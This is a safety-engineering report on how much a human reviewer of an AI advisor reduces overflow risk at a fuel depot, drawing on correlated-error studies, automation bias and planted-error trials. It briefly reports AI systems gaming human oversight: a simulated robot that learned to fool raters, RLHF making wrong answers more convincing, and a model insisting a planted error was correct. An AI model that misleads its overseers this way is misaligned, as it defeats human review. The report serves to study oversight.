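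An analyst needs to check whether the reviewer's means of action is shared with later layers, as well as with the AI. INERIS lets an analyst count only the weaker of two human barriers if both depend on the same valve, operator or means of communication. At the depot, the reviewer refuses a quantity by not starting the pump, while the trip closes the inlet valve, so the two actions are separate. If the reviewer could stop a transfer only by closing that inlet valve, a jammed valve would make both the review and the trip fail.

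### A ship that followed false data

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Safety Recommendation* (1997), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the navigation error to a satellite positioning receiver whose antenna cable came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. Without a signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's heading and speed. The autopilot could not detect the change and no longer corrected for wind and current, so the ship drifted until it was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

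The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but this was not an independent check on the autopilot because they took the coordinates from the same receiver. The plots matched the planned course however far the ship had drifted. An automatic alarm couldn't detect the drift either, because it compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own estimate, and both were now using the same heading and speed.

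The officers could also have checked the ship's position against Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system that the second officer knew to be accurate in that area. Lookouts reported a flashing red light and blue and white water ahead, neither of which fitted the supposed position. The second officer did nothing about either report, and the NTSB named overreliance on the automated system among the probable causes. Shared data therefore explains why the routine check failed, but not why the officers ignored the later warnings. How readily people defer to automation is a separate question, covered after the next section.

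The radar did not depend on the faulty receiver. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar at about the expected time and took it for the one marking the entrance to the traffic lanes, but it was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west. He did not confirm which buoy it was because the position on the display seemed to make that unnecessary. A reviewer can likewise have an independent measurement and still interpret it using the AI's false data, so the analyst has to ask how the reviewer uses each source as well as where it comes from.

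### The lowest PFD a reviewer can have

Shared data puts a limit on the credit for a review, however careful the reviewer is. Let *s* be the share of dangerous recommendations that come from false data on which the reviewer also relies, with nothing else available to reveal the fault. The reviewer misses all of these. Let *p* be the reviewer's PFD on the remaining dangerous recommendations. Then:

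Reviewer's PFD = *s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × *p*

The second term cannot be negative, so the PFD cannot be lower than *s*. If 40% of the depot's dangerous recommendations come from shared data and the reviewer has a PFD of 0.1 on the rest:

0.4 + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.46

The credit is about 2.2 instead of ten, the same as in the earlier example where the AI sent only 60% of the dangerous cases for review. With a PFD of 0.46, the accident frequency at the depot is 1 × 0.46 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.00046 a year, nearly five times the target.

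| Share from shared data (*s*) | Credit if PFD on the rest is 0.1 | Credit if PFD on the rest is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

A tenfold credit therefore requires *s* to be below 0.1, and that is enough only if the reviewer catches almost all the other errors. If the reviewer's PFD on those errors is 0.05, *s* can be at most about 0.05, and if it is 0.1, *s* must be zero.

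The formula assumes that the reviewer never notices false data, which may be too pessimistic. Supervisors at Buncefield sometimes noticed that the gauge had stuck and freed it. If the depot's reviewer could recognise half of the false readings, the 0.4 in the calculation would become 0.2 and the PFD would be 0.26. The depot would need evidence that the reviewer can recognise half, and a reason to expect this to happen in time. A test that used only the AI's miscalculations would provide neither, and would give a PFD of 0.1.

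Estimating *s* is difficult when dangerous recommendations are rare. At one a year, the depot would have only ten cases after a decade. Maintenance records may show how often a gauge sticks or someone enters a wrong level, but they may be badly incomplete. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the gauge on the Buncefield tank had stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December 2005. Staff had not recorded this in the defects log, and the operations manager did not know how often it was happening. An analyst who relied on that log would have greatly underestimated *s*.

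Until there is a good estimate, the depot can analyse false data as a separate scenario and give the reviewer no credit in it, as with the operators' typing mistakes. In the example the total is still 0.00046 a year, but separating the scenarios shows that most of the risk comes from the data, so repairing the gauge would reduce it more than asking the reviewer to concentrate harder.

Improving the AI can reduce the credit for reviewing it. Suppose a new version makes 90% fewer mistakes of its own but uses the same faulty data. Dangerous recommendations fall from 1 a year to 0.46, of which 0.4 still come from the data. The share *s* rises to 0.87, and the reviewer's credit drops from 2.2 to about 1.1. The number of dangerous quantities that get past the reviewer falls only from 0.46 to about 0.41 a year. If the analyst kept the old credit, the calculation would give about 0.21, roughly half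 the true figure.

All these calculations assume that the automatic trip has its own level sensor. If every shared fault were a stuck gauge and the trip used that gauge too, the 0.4 dangerous quantities a year would get past both the reviewer and the trip. Multiplying by the 0.1 probability of ignition with people present gives 0.04 accidents a year, 400 times the target. The analyst should therefore trace the trip's inputs along with the reviewer's, even if the depot claims no credit for the review.

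## Measuring whether people and AI fail on the same cases

Giving the reviewer separate data removes one reason for the reviewer and the AI advisor to fail together, but they may still do so because some cases are hard for both. Suppose the depot's reviewer dips the tank and never looks at the gauge that the AI uses. If part of the last delivery is still in the pipeline when a new one is due, both may overestimate the free space by leaving out the amount yet to arrive, even though no instrument has failed and neither has copied the other.

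Researchers measure whether people and an AI fail on the same cases by having each judge those cases separately. People who have already seen the AI's answer may follow it without enough checking (automation bias), which is a different cause of joint failure.

### Why hard cases break the multiplication

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that such programs fail independently only if the proportion of programmers whose programs would get an input wrong is the same for practically every input. If some inputs are harder than others, two programs will fail together more often than multiplying their individual failure rates would predict, even if the teams worked separately.

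A person and an AI differ more than two programmers do, so each needs a separate failure rate for each kind of case. Ghanem gives the result for one party that makes errors and another that checks for them. Applied to a review, it reads:

P(AI errs and reviewer misses it) = AI's average error rate × reviewer's average miss rate + covariance

The miss rate is the chance that the reviewer would overlook a dangerous error if the case contained one. The covariance measures whether this rate and the AI's error rate rise and fall together from case to case. To calculate it, the analyst finds how far each rate is above or below its average in each case, multiplies the two differences, and averages the products over all cases. If the covariance is zero, multiplying the two average rates gives the correct joint failure rate. If it is positive, the joint failure rate is higher than that product. If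 it is negative, the joint failure rate is lower, because the reviewer tends to miss fewer errors in the kinds of cases where the AI makes more.

In an example with made-up figures, 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard:

| Cases | Share of cases | AI's error rate | Reviewer's miss rate | Joint failures, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.009% |
| Hard | 10% | 5% | 60% | 0.300% |
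| All | 100% | 0.68% | 10.5% | 0.309% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.0068 × 0.105, or about 0.071% of cases. The true figure is 0.309%, and the difference of 0.238 percentage points is the covariance.

Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence would predict, so a ratio of 1 means independence. Here it is 0.309 / 0.071, or about 4.3. The ratio also equals the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's errors divided by the reviewer's miss rate on errors spread evenly over all cases. The first rate is about 45% (0.309 / 0.68), because almost three quarters of the AI's errors are in hard cases, and the second is 10.5%.

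If the depot planted false quantities in randomly chosen transfers, it would measure a PFD of about 0.1 and claim a credit of nearly ten. The PFD for the AI's own errors is 0.45, so the credit is only 2.2. The accident frequency would be 1 × 0.45 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.00045 a year, which is over four times the target.

Training the reviewer on typical cases would hardly help catch the AI's errors. If the miss rate in easy cases fell from 5% to 1%, the average would fall from 10.5% to 6.9%, an apparent improvement of a third. But the reviewer would still miss 44% of the AI's errors. Halving the miss rate in hard cases instead would reduce the share of AI errors missed to 23%.

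It also matters which cases the AI gets wrong. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the covariance formula to software that helps radiologists find cancers on mammograms. They argued that a program especially good at detecting the cancers radiologists find hardest could be very useful even if it did much worse on most others. In the example above, if the AI made three times as many errors, but made them equally often in easy and hard cases, the reviewer would miss an AI error in about 0.21% of cases, compared with 0.31% for the more accurate AI.

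Strigini and colleagues also warn against assuming that people who work separately from a machine fail independently of it. Working separately means only that the software's result does not change the reader's chance of an error on a given mammogram, and some mammograms can still be harder for both the reader and the software.

### What paired studies have found

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. The programs were individually very reliable, but more than one failed on the same test far more often than independence predicted. *N-Version Programming with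 Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that later work traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

Mammography offers a closer parallel to pairing a person with an AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that lesions radiologists have trouble diagnosing are also difficult for AI. ecancer's *Radiologists, AI systems show differences in breast-cancer screenings, new case study finds* (2022) describes work at New York University that found significant differences between radiologists and AI. Both findings can be true, because a radiologist and an AI may examine an image in different ways and still both miss a faint tumour. Neither account gives the rate at which both fail on the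 same case, which an analyst would need.

The largest medical comparison does allow an estimate. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written descriptions of patients from an online platform for doctors. Physicians had already supplied 40,762 sets of diagnoses, and the study gave them no AI help. The researchers gave the same descriptions to five language models and counted a case as missed if the correct diagnosis appeared nowhere in the answer.

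Individual physicians missed 49% of cases overall. Among the cases a given model missed, they missed 62% to 70%, depending on the model. The coincident-failure ratio is therefore about 1.3 to 1.4. Physicians still gave the right diagnosis in about a third of the cases a model missed, and combining their answers with those of a model did better than using either alone.

The overlap was greater for better models. The most accurate of the five missed 34% of cases, and physicians missed about 70% of those. The least accurate missed 54%, and physicians missed about 62% of those. The better models had apparently solved more of the cases that people find easy, so the cases they still missed were harder for people too. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the same overlap may not hold for current ones.

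A small study of a newer model had a similar result. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two groups of physicians on 40 cases. A group counted as correct on a case if more than half of its diagnoses were right. Before getting help from the AI, the senior physicians failed on 17 cases (43%). The model failed on four, and the senior physicians failed on all four of those. If the failures were unrelated, this would happen about 3% of the time. Four cases are too few to estimate a ratio, but a reviewer who caught none of the model's errors would have earned no credit as a protection layer.

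Outside medicine, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts, recognising deception and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. At least three people judged each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the group's. The groups were wrong on 37.5% of all items and on about 63% of the items the AI got wrong, a rate 1.7 times as high. The raters were online workers, and Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which AI models did poorly, so these error rates are not a guide to how trained operators would do on familiar work.

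People and AI can also fail almost independently. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of fine-tuned models and a panel of 48 experts judged 89 management pitches. The AI and the expert majority were both wrong on 20 pitches, close to the 19 or so expected if their errors were independent. The expert majority was wrong on 61% of the pitches that the AI got wrong and 57% of those it got right. With so few pitches, the study could have missed a moderate tendency to fail on the same ones. It is also a poor model for a safety review, because the experts were right less often than a coin toss would be on a two-way choice.

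The table compares these results. Some of the figures come from simple arithmetic on the published counts and percentages.

| People judging without AI help | Missed overall | Missed among the AI's errors | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual physicians, written cases | 49% | 62–70% | 1.3–1.4 | 2.0 |
| Groups of five physicians, written cases | 22% | 35–45% | 1.6–2.0 | 4.5 |
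| Groups of three or more online raters, safety tasks | 37.5% | 63% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Senior physicians, rare diseases | 43% | 100% (4 of 4) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Panel of 48 experts, management pitches | 58% | 61% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last column is there because nobody can miss more than 100% of the AI's errors, which limits how high the ratio can go. A reviewer who misses half of all cases can't have a ratio above 2, however completely the failures overlap, while one who misses 10% on average could have a ratio of up to 10. In Zöller and colleagues' study, groups of five physicians missed less than half as many cases as individual physicians did, but their ratio was higher. An analyst therefore can't take a ratio of 1.4 from error-prone physicians and apply it to an operator who rarely makes mistakes, so the depot needs to know how often its own reviewer misses its own AI's errors.

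Even a modest overlap would matter there. With an average miss rate of 10% and a ratio of 1.7, the PFD would be 0.17 and the accident frequency would be 0.00017 a year, which is above the target.

#### Wrong in different ways

Studies like these may also underrate reviewers. Suppose a tank has room for 300 cubic metres, the AI recommends adding 500, and the reviewer calculates that there is room for 400. Both are wrong, so a researcher would count a shared error. But the reviewer would still reject the 500, and the tank would not overflow.

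Zöller and colleagues found that a physician and a model agreed on their first-choice diagnosis less often when both were wrong than they did across all cases. If a disagreement leads the reviewer to stop and investigate, some shared errors would do no harm. This advantage disappears when the reviewer has only two choices, such as labeling a plan safe or unsafe, because a reviewer and a model that are both wrong have given the same answer.

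For the depot, the useful count is how often the reviewer's own figure would have allowed the AI's dangerous quantity. A site would have to collect such counts itself. Amoei and colleagues know of no published study that counts which errors unaided clinicians and a fixed language model share, and which only one of them makes, on cases from the hospital planning to use the model. They propose an audit to count these errors.

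### Errors that survive because people approve of them

People and AI can fail on the same cases because those cases are difficult, and training can add to this overlap. Many developers train language models on human ratings. People compare answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. When raters notice a mistake, they mark the answer down and the model becomes less likely to repeat it, but the training may reward mistakes they miss.

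In an early example from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. One robot was meant to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object instead. The raters had only the camera's view, so this looked like a grasp to them.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues looked for the same effect in text by comparing language models before and after training on human feedback. They reported that people checking answers under time limits approved wrong ones more often after the models were trained this way, although the models had not become better at the tasks. Shi and colleagues list this among the risks of relying on human judgement, which can reward behaviour that "looks good" without being good. They cannot tell from their own figures how much of the overlap comes from training, because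 they did not compare the same models with and without it.

In a made-up example, a model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones before such training. Reviewers miss 5% of the obvious errors and 60% of the subtle ones, or 65 of the 200, which gives a PFD of 0.33. Training on the reviewers' judgements removes 90 of the obvious errors but only 30 of the subtle ones. Reviewers then miss about 43 of the remaining 80, so fewer errors get through. But the PFD rises to 0.53 and the credit falls from about 3.1 to 1.9, much as it fell when the depot's AI improved but kept using faulty data.

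In this example, the training improves safety overall because it only removes errors. It could instead make wrong answers more persuasive, as Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported, and reviewers could then miss more errors.

The depot would face this problem if its supplier trained the AI on operators' decisions to accept or reject quantities. The AI would learn to avoid quantities that look absurd. It would learn much less about a quantity that looks ordinary but is 50 cubic metres too large, particularly if the trip prevented the overflow and nobody traced the cause. Measured tank levels would be better training data because operators' opinions do not affect them. The supplier should be able to tell the depot which kind of data it used.

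### Asking a second model

A reviewer who is unsure about a recommendation might ask another AI model to check it. This is cheap and quick, but a second model is often more similar to the first than a person is.

Shi and colleagues measured how strongly errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. The correlation was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. The two models were both wrong on about 25% of the test items, while a group of people and either model were both wrong on 21% to 22%. Zöller and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine, where models agreed with each other more often than with physicians, especially when both were wrong.

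The gap may be wider in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. It cites earlier work that typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. Neither range measures how closely a person's errors correlate with an AI's.

AI models from different suppliers can still make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even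 after the researchers accounted for these similarities. Two models from companies with no publicly known connection chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

This measure counts how often two models give the same wrong answer, whereas the coincident-failure ratio is based on how often both are wrong. Matching wrong answers are more dangerous than differing ones for a reviewer who compares them, because when two models agree on a wrong quantity, the reviewer sees no sign that anything needs checking.

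In Zietsman (2026), four AI reviewers each checked five short programs five times. Each program contained a planted mistake that broke a rule in a specialised field. One program swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Three reviewers missed this every time, and one of them, a Claude model, repeatedly asserted that the swapped values were correct. Gemini caught it every time. All four reviewers missed a mistake in a rule about medical diagnosis codes on every attempt. The results cannot give a general failure rate, because Zietsman planted the mistakes to test whether AI reviewers miss the same ones, and two of the four reviewers used Claude models. They do suggest looking for local rules at the depot that no model has seen in its training data, such as a lower filling limit on one repaired tank.

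Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem of shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

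Voting worked better when Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs written by AI. At least two of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, 3.7 times the 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. About two thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures. The two studies differ partly in their baselines, since the vote on Colombian law lost to the best single model and the vote among programs beat the average program. A site that does not know which model is best could still gain from a vote, but it could not calculate the gain by multiplying failure rates.

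Suppose the earlier example with easy and hard cases includes a second model that, when asked to check a quantity, misses 10% of errors in easy cases and 80% in hard ones, or 17% on average. The reviewer alone misses 45% of the AI's errors. If the reviewer checks every quantity as before, and an objection from either the reviewer or the second model stops the transfer, about 35% of the AI's errors still get through and the credit rises from 2.2 to 2.8. Multiplying the reviewer's average miss rate by the second model's would give 0.105 × 0.17, or 0.018, and a credit of 56.

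Even the smaller gain depends on how the reviewer uses the second model. In an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, described by Amoei and colleagues, a model repeated all of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. The reviewer should therefore give the second model the delivery order and the dip reading, but not the first AI's recommendation. If the reviewer stops checking whenever the second model agrees, the review becomes no better than that model. In the example, 61% of the AI's errors would then get through, and the credit would drop to 1.6, which is less than the reviewer earned alone.

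## How often reviewers accept wrong recommendations

The figures so far come from people who judged each case without seeing the AI's answer. The depot's reviewer sees the AI advisor's quantity first, and may accept a wrong number that they would not have calculated themselves. Amoei and colleagues warn that independence measured by assessing a clinician and a model separately can collapse once the two interact. The analyst therefore needs the share of wrong recommendations that people accept after seeing them, which is the reviewer's PFD.

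### What seeing the answer changes

Suppose a tank has room for 300 cubic metres and the AI recommends 500. A reviewer who has seen the 500 tends to judge other evidence against it, which psychologists call anchoring. If a smudged dip reading could mean either 300 or 500 cubic metres of free space, 500 will seem more likely to the reviewer.

Reviewers also search for less evidence when they are given a recommendation. An operator calculating a quantity must find the level, the tank's capacity and how much is still in the pipeline, while one who only has to approve a quantity can stop at the first fact that fits. *Black Box Warning* quotes aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, who concluded that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have.

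People also check less when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. This is a problem for the depot, because dipping the tank is the most independent check but also takes the most work.

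All of this can happen on a reviewer's first day, but complacency usually takes longer because it grows out of a long run of correct recommendations. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who distinguished complacency, a tendency to rely on the automation, from automation bias, adopting its advice without independent verification. They explained both by how people divide their attention. At the depot, an operator with automation bias might glance at the level and use the AI's figure of 500 to resolve any doubt. A complacent operator, after two years without a wrong quantity, might approve the number while talking on the phone. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can measure automation bias but little of the complacency that builds up over years.

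### Shared errors and changed minds

A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation may have either made the same mistake independently or had the right answer and given it up.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, provide figures for both. They combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 two-way decisions by 1,229 people, on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy images and fake videos. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases. In 13% of all cases it was wrong and contradicted a person who was right, and people then kept their own answer 80% of the time. In the other 10%, the person and the AI were wrong together. For every 100 cases, that gives:

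Already wrong, like the AI: 10

Right at first, then persuaded by the AI: 13 × 0.2 = 2.6

Wrong recommendations accepted: 12.6 out of 23, or about 55%

The PFD is therefore about 0.55, which gives a credit of 1.8. This estimate is rough because it combines rounded averages from very different tasks and assumes that nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with. Even so, about four fifths of the accepted errors were shared errors, and the rest came from deference.

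The same calculation works for any reviewer. If *a* is the share of the AI's dangerous errors that the reviewer would miss alone, and *d* is the chance that the AI's answer overrides a correct judgement:

Reviewer's PFD = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *d*

If the depot's reviewer would miss 10% of the dangerous quantities working alone, and defers to the AI on 20% of the rest, the PFD is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2), or 0.28. The credit falls from 10 to 3.6, and the accident frequency rises to 0.00028 a year. A reviewer who never works out a quantity before seeing the AI's has no answer of their own to defend, so *d* could well be higher than 0.2.

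People also reject correct advice. When the AI was right and they were wrong, Berger's participants took its advice only 34% of the time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. In the overflow scenario, rejecting correct advice is the safer error, because refusing a correct quantity delays a transfer but cannot overfill a tank.

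### A trial with AI-trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., NEJM AI, 2026) reports a trial of whether physicians trained in AI still accept its wrong recommendations. The 44 physicians, in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

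The physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. For the first-choice diagnosis alone, the averages were 76.1% and 90.5%, with an adjusted gap of 18 percentage points.

The score covers more than whether physicians accepted wrong advice, so the 14 points are not equivalent to a PFD of 0.14. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for three possible diagnoses, for the findings for and against each, for a final diagnosis and for the next steps. A physician could accept the AI's wrong diagnosis and still earn points for the rest. The average also includes the three cases with sound advice. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, about 30% of the participants did not consult ChatGPT, so they could neither accept its errors nor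 catch them.

The first-choice diagnoses give a rough idea of the scale. If the physicians with flawed advice matched the others on the three sound cases, getting 90.5% right, they must have got about 62% right on the flawed ones to average 76.1% over all six. They would then have been wrong on about 38% of the cases with bad advice, compared with 9.5% for physicians who had good advice. That 38% is still not a PFD, because some of the wrong diagnoses may not have been the AI's, and because the physicians who never looked at the advice lower the figure.

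The trial may show how false information from any source affects physicians, rather than a special deference to machines. Its design cannot rule this out, because the comparison group received correct advice from the same AI and nobody received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an older experiment by Gaube and colleagues that also fits this explanation. People had written all of the advice in that experiment, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made physicians less accurate under either label.

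If reviewers accept wrong recommendations because they trust machines too much, the depot could teach its operators to be sceptical of AI. But if any plausible false number has the same effect, the AI's figure would be just as misleading when a supervisor passed it on by telephone as when it appeared on the screen. Scepticism about AI would then help less, and reviewers would need facts that don't come through the AI.

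The reason a reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation matters much less for the PFD than how many dangerous quantities get past the reviewer. At the depot, an overflow is equally likely whether the operator trusted the machine or simply believed the number. The reason would affect the estimate only if an analyst wanted to reuse that estimate elsewhere, such as for someone who checks a colleague's work.

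### When reviewers catch most mistakes

Law students did better in a study of default judgments, catching most of an AI assistant's mistakes. A default judgment is a court's ruling against a defendant who never responded, and Los Angeles court staff review up to 30,000 requests for them a year in debt cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built to check seven legal requirements and cite the relevant lines in the case file. It was tested with 66 law students, some of whom worked without it. Those who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster.

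"Most" means that students accepted fewer than 50% of the assistant's mistakes, but that share combines mistakes with very different consequences. If the assistant reports a defect that isn't there and the student agrees, a debt collector has to redo some paperwork, whereas agreeing when it overlooks a real defect may cause somebody to lose wages over a debt that nobody proved. An analyst would want the PFD for overlooked defects alone.

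The study's detection rates come closer to measuring how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations. Students with the assistant missed 14 of 89 defects (16%), and students without it missed 22 of 89 (25%). But the assistant had correctly pointed out some of the 89, and a student who agreed with it on those had no AI error to catch. Students could have missed a much higher share of the defects that the assistant overlooked.

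The students also had up to ten minutes for each case, while court staff average about four. In a random sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The court had granted all 92, so its ordinary review, which used no AI, caught none of the six. Reviewers in a workplace may therefore not match the results of an experiment.

The citations probably helped. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations from an AI can make people rely on it too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. Finding the date of a last payment in 55 pages takes a while, but checking a highlighted date takes seconds. A confident paragraph about why 500 cubic metres is a sensible quantity would give the depot's operator more to read without providing anything they could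 check.

#### Experience helps, but not always enough

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 radiology residents read written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. When the estimate was wrong, residents early in their training recommended the right treatment or follow-up in 45.3% of cases, and advanced residents in 89.3%. The first group therefore accepted the wrong advice in at most 55% of cases, and the second in at most 11%. These are upper limits because a resident can also make a mistake without following the AI.

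The dangerous error here is a low risk estimate for a malignant tumour. Given such an estimate, early-stage residents chose the wrong management 52% of the time, and advanced residents 4%. The 4% is one wrong answer out of 25, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%, which would lower the advanced group's credit from 25 to five. The false estimates also differed from those in the correct version by a median of 41 percentage points, which makes them easier to notice than a tank quantity that is 50 cubic metres too high.

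*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave less protection. The 27 radiologists read actual images, and the supposed AI's first ten suggestions were right so that they would trust it. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong, and on those the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating 54.5% of the time and the inexperienced ones 80.2%.

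Experts outside medicine can miss many errors too. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to check an AI system that rates teaching videos, and planted errors in some of its ratings. The experts objected to 44% of the errors, which gives a PFD of 0.56. They caught 51% of the errors in which the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those in which it overlooked something. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians who reviewed AI drafts of messages to patients did worse, catching about a quarter to a third of planted errors.

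The best result comes from the smallest sample. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a case in which an AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false statement, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. One miss in six gives a PFD of 0.17, but a single error reviewed by six people is too little data to support that figure.

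Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how often they accept wrong recommendations. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people checking the step-by-step records of AI agents missed small errors with large effects. With a redesigned display, people found errors faster and felt more confident but were not meaningfully more accurate.

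### Control rooms

The setting most similar to the depot is a simulated control room. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, operated a simulated formaldehyde plant during three equipment failures. One group had an AI system that suggested what to do.

Many in that group ignored the AI's suggestions and used the ordinary on-screen procedures. Several did not notice the suggestions at first. Others tried to follow both, thought they conflicted, and gave up on the AI. Some turned to the AI only when they saw they had no time to work through the procedure.

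Amazu and colleagues did not report planting wrong advice, so their experiment can't be used to estimate a PFD. It shows that an operator who usually ignores an AI may still rely on it when rushed, which is also when its advice is hardest to check. An analyst who observed only quiet shifts would see the operator being sceptical and might estimate too low a PFD.

### Which results give a PFD

A PFD is calculated only from cases in which the AI was wrong, but many published results use a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, and in 38 of 560 assessments they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. That is 7% of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in 140 of the 560, the same 38 would be 27% of its errors, and the errors the experts had already made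 themselves would add to that figure.

| Reviewers and task | Wrong recommendations accepted | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way decisions, ten datasets | About 55% | Many participants had no special training |
| Early-stage radiology residents | At most 55% | Invented written cases |
| Advanced radiology residents | At most 11% | Invented written cases, ten residents |
| Experts, ratings of teaching videos | 56% | Little danger if an error gets through |
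| Physicians, draft messages | About 67–75% | Planted errors |
| Law students, default judgments | Under 50% | Includes harmless mistakes |
| Emergency physicians, discharge notes | 1 of 6 | A single error |
| AI-trained physicians, diagnosis | Not calculable | Composite score, optional advice |
| Experts, tumour cell estimates | Not calculable | Share of all assessments |
| Simulated control room | Not measured | No planted wrong advice reported |

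None of these results justifies giving an untested reviewer a PFD of 0.1. The advanced residents came close to that figure, but the errors were large and in a field they had trained in for years. An operator who knows the tanks and has a simple subtraction to check might do as well or better, but the depot would have to show that its operators do.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Wrong advice was common in most of these experiments. It made up half the cases for the physicians who received flawed advice, 23% in the ten datasets and about a quarter of the ratings in *EduPanel*. At the depot it makes up only 0.5%, and people are worse at finding things they rarely see.

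In *EduPanel*, the experts objected in 44% of their 312 judgements of planted errors and 10% of their 960 judgements of correct ratings. That is about 137 justified objections and 96 unjustified ones, so about 59% of their objections were correct.

If the depot's reviewer had the same ability, then in a year with one dangerous quantity and 199 safe ones, the reviewer would raise 0.44 justified objections on average and about 20 unjustified ones. Only one objection in 46 would be right. Each of the others would delay a transfer unnecessarily, and the reviewer would soon want stronger evidence before objecting again.

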